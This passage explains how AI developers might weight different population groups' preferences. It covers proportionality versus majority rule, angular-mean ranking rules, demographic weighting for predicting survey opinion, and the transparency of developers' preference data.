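### Why proportion conflicts with majority rule

Kim and colleagues also prove that no rule can be proportional in their sense and always pick the majority winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. The proof needs only two answers:

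1. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer X to Z.
2. A rule that always picks the majority winner must give X every time.
3. Z then has a chance of 0, although 20 per cent of people rank it first.
4. Z's ratio is 0 ÷ 0.2 = 0, so the rule is not proportional at any level above zero.

The same argument works for a 51–49 split. It follows directly from the two definitions, so a better algorithm can't avoid it. But it applies to each question separately, so a model that gives one fixed answer to each question could still satisfy the smaller group on a fifth of them, as long as it did not always follow the majority.

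### Proportion across many decisions

*The End Justifies the Mean*, by Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), looks for a fixed rule of this kind. Their rules rank items by adding up features, each multiplied by a weight. A rule for ranking answers might put a high weight on length and a low one on the number of examples. One can draw a group's preferred weights as an arrow. If the items' features vary evenly in all directions, two rules agree on a share of pairs equal to

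1 − (angle between their arrows ÷ 180°).

The usual way to combine groups is to average their weights. Baharav and colleagues use the angular mean instead, which is the arrow that minimises the sum of

(group's population share) × (angle to the group's arrow)².

With groups of 80 and 20 per cent, this arrow lies a fifth of the way from the larger group's to the smaller group's. The next table shows how often each group would agree with the resulting rankings:

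| Angle between the groups | Ordinary average: larger / smaller | Angular mean: larger / smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 92% / 58% | 90% / 60% |
| 150° | 95% / 22% | 83% / 33% |
| 180° | 100% / 0% | 80% / 20% |

Baharav and colleagues prove that under the angular mean, every group agrees with at least its proportional share of comparisons in the long run.

The rule in the last row can depend on features that neither group cares about. Suppose the larger group wants long answers, the smaller group wants short ones, and neither cares about anything else. To turn the arrow by 36 degrees, the rule has to give weight to some other feature, such as the number of headings. The smaller group then gets its way in a fifth of comparisons only because the headings happened to favour the shorter answer. This is effectively a lottery, with the advantage that it treats the same case the same way each time.

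Long-run proportion also doesn't guarantee a fair result in each batch of items. The two groups disagree about all three pairs formed by X, Y and Z. The smaller group's share is 0.6 of a pair, but any ranking agrees with it on a whole number of pairs, so one group must get less than its share. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of their kind can guarantee proportion within batches, even when the shares are whole numbers. The shortfall shrinks quickly as batches grow.

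Researchers tested the rules on people's priorities for self-driving cars, kidney transplants and food donations. In the original data, people mostly agreed, and every rule easily gave everyone their share. They then kept only the two features that divided people most. In the kidney data, the worst-treated person got 0.3 of their share under the ordinary average and 3.3 times their share under the angular mean. But the guaranteed share was tiny because each of the 404 people counted as a separate group, so even 3.3 times that share is less than 1 per cent of comparisons.

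A rule that adjusted within each batch did much better, at 76 times. It reduced people's weight once they had got something they wanted. Its drawback is that nobody can specify in advance how much each feature will count.

### When equal weights predict opinion better

Group weights also matter when a developer uses a model to estimate what a population thinks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, do this without training a new model. Their system divides a country into groups by traits such as age, gender and religion, has a language model write several points of view for each group, and predicts how a person with each view would answer a survey question. It then combines the groups in one of three ways, where *w* is a group's share of the population and *n* is the number of groups:

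- **Population weights:** *w*
- **Equal weights:** 1 ÷ *n*
- **Inverse weights:** (1 − *w*) ÷ (*n* − 1)

If two groups make up 80 and 20 per cent of the population, inverse weighting gives them weights of 20 and 80 per cent. With the scores in the example, Z would then win with 8.0, against 6.2 for Y and 2.0 for X. But when there are many groups, inverse weights are almost equal. With 16 groups, one with 20 per cent of the population has a weight of 5.3 per cent and one with 1 per cent has 6.6 per cent, compared with 6.25 per cent each under equal weighting.

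Wu and colleagues compared the estimates with real surveys from 131 countries, using four language models. Population weights scored between 0.275 and 0.288 on a distance measure where zero is a perfect match. Equal and inverse weights both scored between 0.267 and 0.287, and equal weights were slightly better overall than the other two.

This is surprising because the real survey results reflect the population. Part of the explanation is that the system made larger errors for larger groups, so population weights gave more influence to its worst estimates. The population shares were also rough, because the system multiplied the shares for separate traits, such as religion and education, as if the traits were unrelated. Equal weights therefore reduced the effect of this system's errors, but as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, that is not a reason to think they are fairer.

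An accurate overall figure can also hide errors about each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two equal-sized groups support an option at 80 and 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two rates still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall.

### What can proportion mean for one model?

A parliament can seat members from both groups, but a model usually gives one answer at a time. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that people call pluralism: showing a range of views, following a perspective that the user specifies, and matching how often each view occurs in a population. Only the last is proportional in the sense used for parliamentary seats.

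**Varying the answers** works well for matters of style. Suppose X is a formal greeting and Z is a casual one. A lottery gives some users a greeting they don't like, but this does little harm, and they can ask for the other. If the model can learn what each user likes, it can give X to the larger group and Z to the smaller one, so that everyone gets a 10. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this kind of personalization on the ground that no way of combining preferences is neutral. Personalization avoids the problem of group weights only where one user's answer has little effect on anyone else.

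The chance to ask again makes a lottery harmless for greetings but a poor way to decide when a model should refuse. Suppose 80 per cent of people want the model to refuse to give instructions for making a poison and 20 per cent want it to help. A proportional model would help one time in five. Someone who asked ten times would have an 89 per cent chance of getting the instructions at least once, which is all they would need. The 80 per cent would have almost none of the protection they wanted, while a chemistry teacher who asked once would probably get nothing.

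The developer could instead hold the lottery once and keep the result. That would prevent repeated attempts, but it would leave a one-in-five chance of imposing a rule on everyone that 80 per cent reject. Drawing separately for each user would treat people differently for no reason, and users could open new accounts to draw again.

**Presenting several views** suits questions on which people disagree and the user wants to understand the disagreement. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage, 20 per cent education and training, 15 per cent a basic income and 10 per cent tax cuts. If a model picks one answer at random in proportion to its support, one user in ten hears only about tax cuts. Describing all four answers and how much support each has would be more useful. Popularity should not decide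 matters of fact, though, and this method doesn't work when people disagree about whether a model should provide certain instructions, because it must either provide or withhold them.

Refusals therefore need one fixed rule, and the developer has to choose the weights behind it. An answer like Y is often available, such as explaining which household chemicals are dangerous together without giving a recipe. Weighting groups by population may miss that answer, as it does in the example. Whether the smaller group should have enough weight to change the result depends on what each side has at stake.

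### Do developers publish their group weights?

No major developer appears to publish the weights it gives to different groups in training. The closest example is the 2023 exercise by Anthropic and CIP, which used a published formula that counted two opinion groups equally, but the model was experimental.

OpenAI is open about other parts of the process. *Our approach to the model spec* describes the Model Spec as a set of "explicit, legible rules", and OpenAI released the data from its 2025 survey. It reviewed the resulting proposals internally, deferring some and setting others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. Staff judgement therefore decided how much each view counted, and no group had a fixed weight.

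The design of the survey also affected how much influence groups had. OpenAI let participants add their own criteria for a good answer but did not show these to other participants, so only the person who wrote a criterion rated it. A concern that many members of a small group shared could therefore look like a series of individual remarks.

If a developer sets no group weights and counts every comparison once, each group's weight is its share of the comparisons, which depends on who was recruited and how much work each person did. Outsiders usually can't calculate these shares, because public preference data rarely include detailed information about the raters, as Sana and colleagues note. Developers could publish the shares without identifying anyone. They would also need to publish the training settings because, depending on them, an 80–20 split in the data can stay 80–20 in the model's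 answers or become a million to one.
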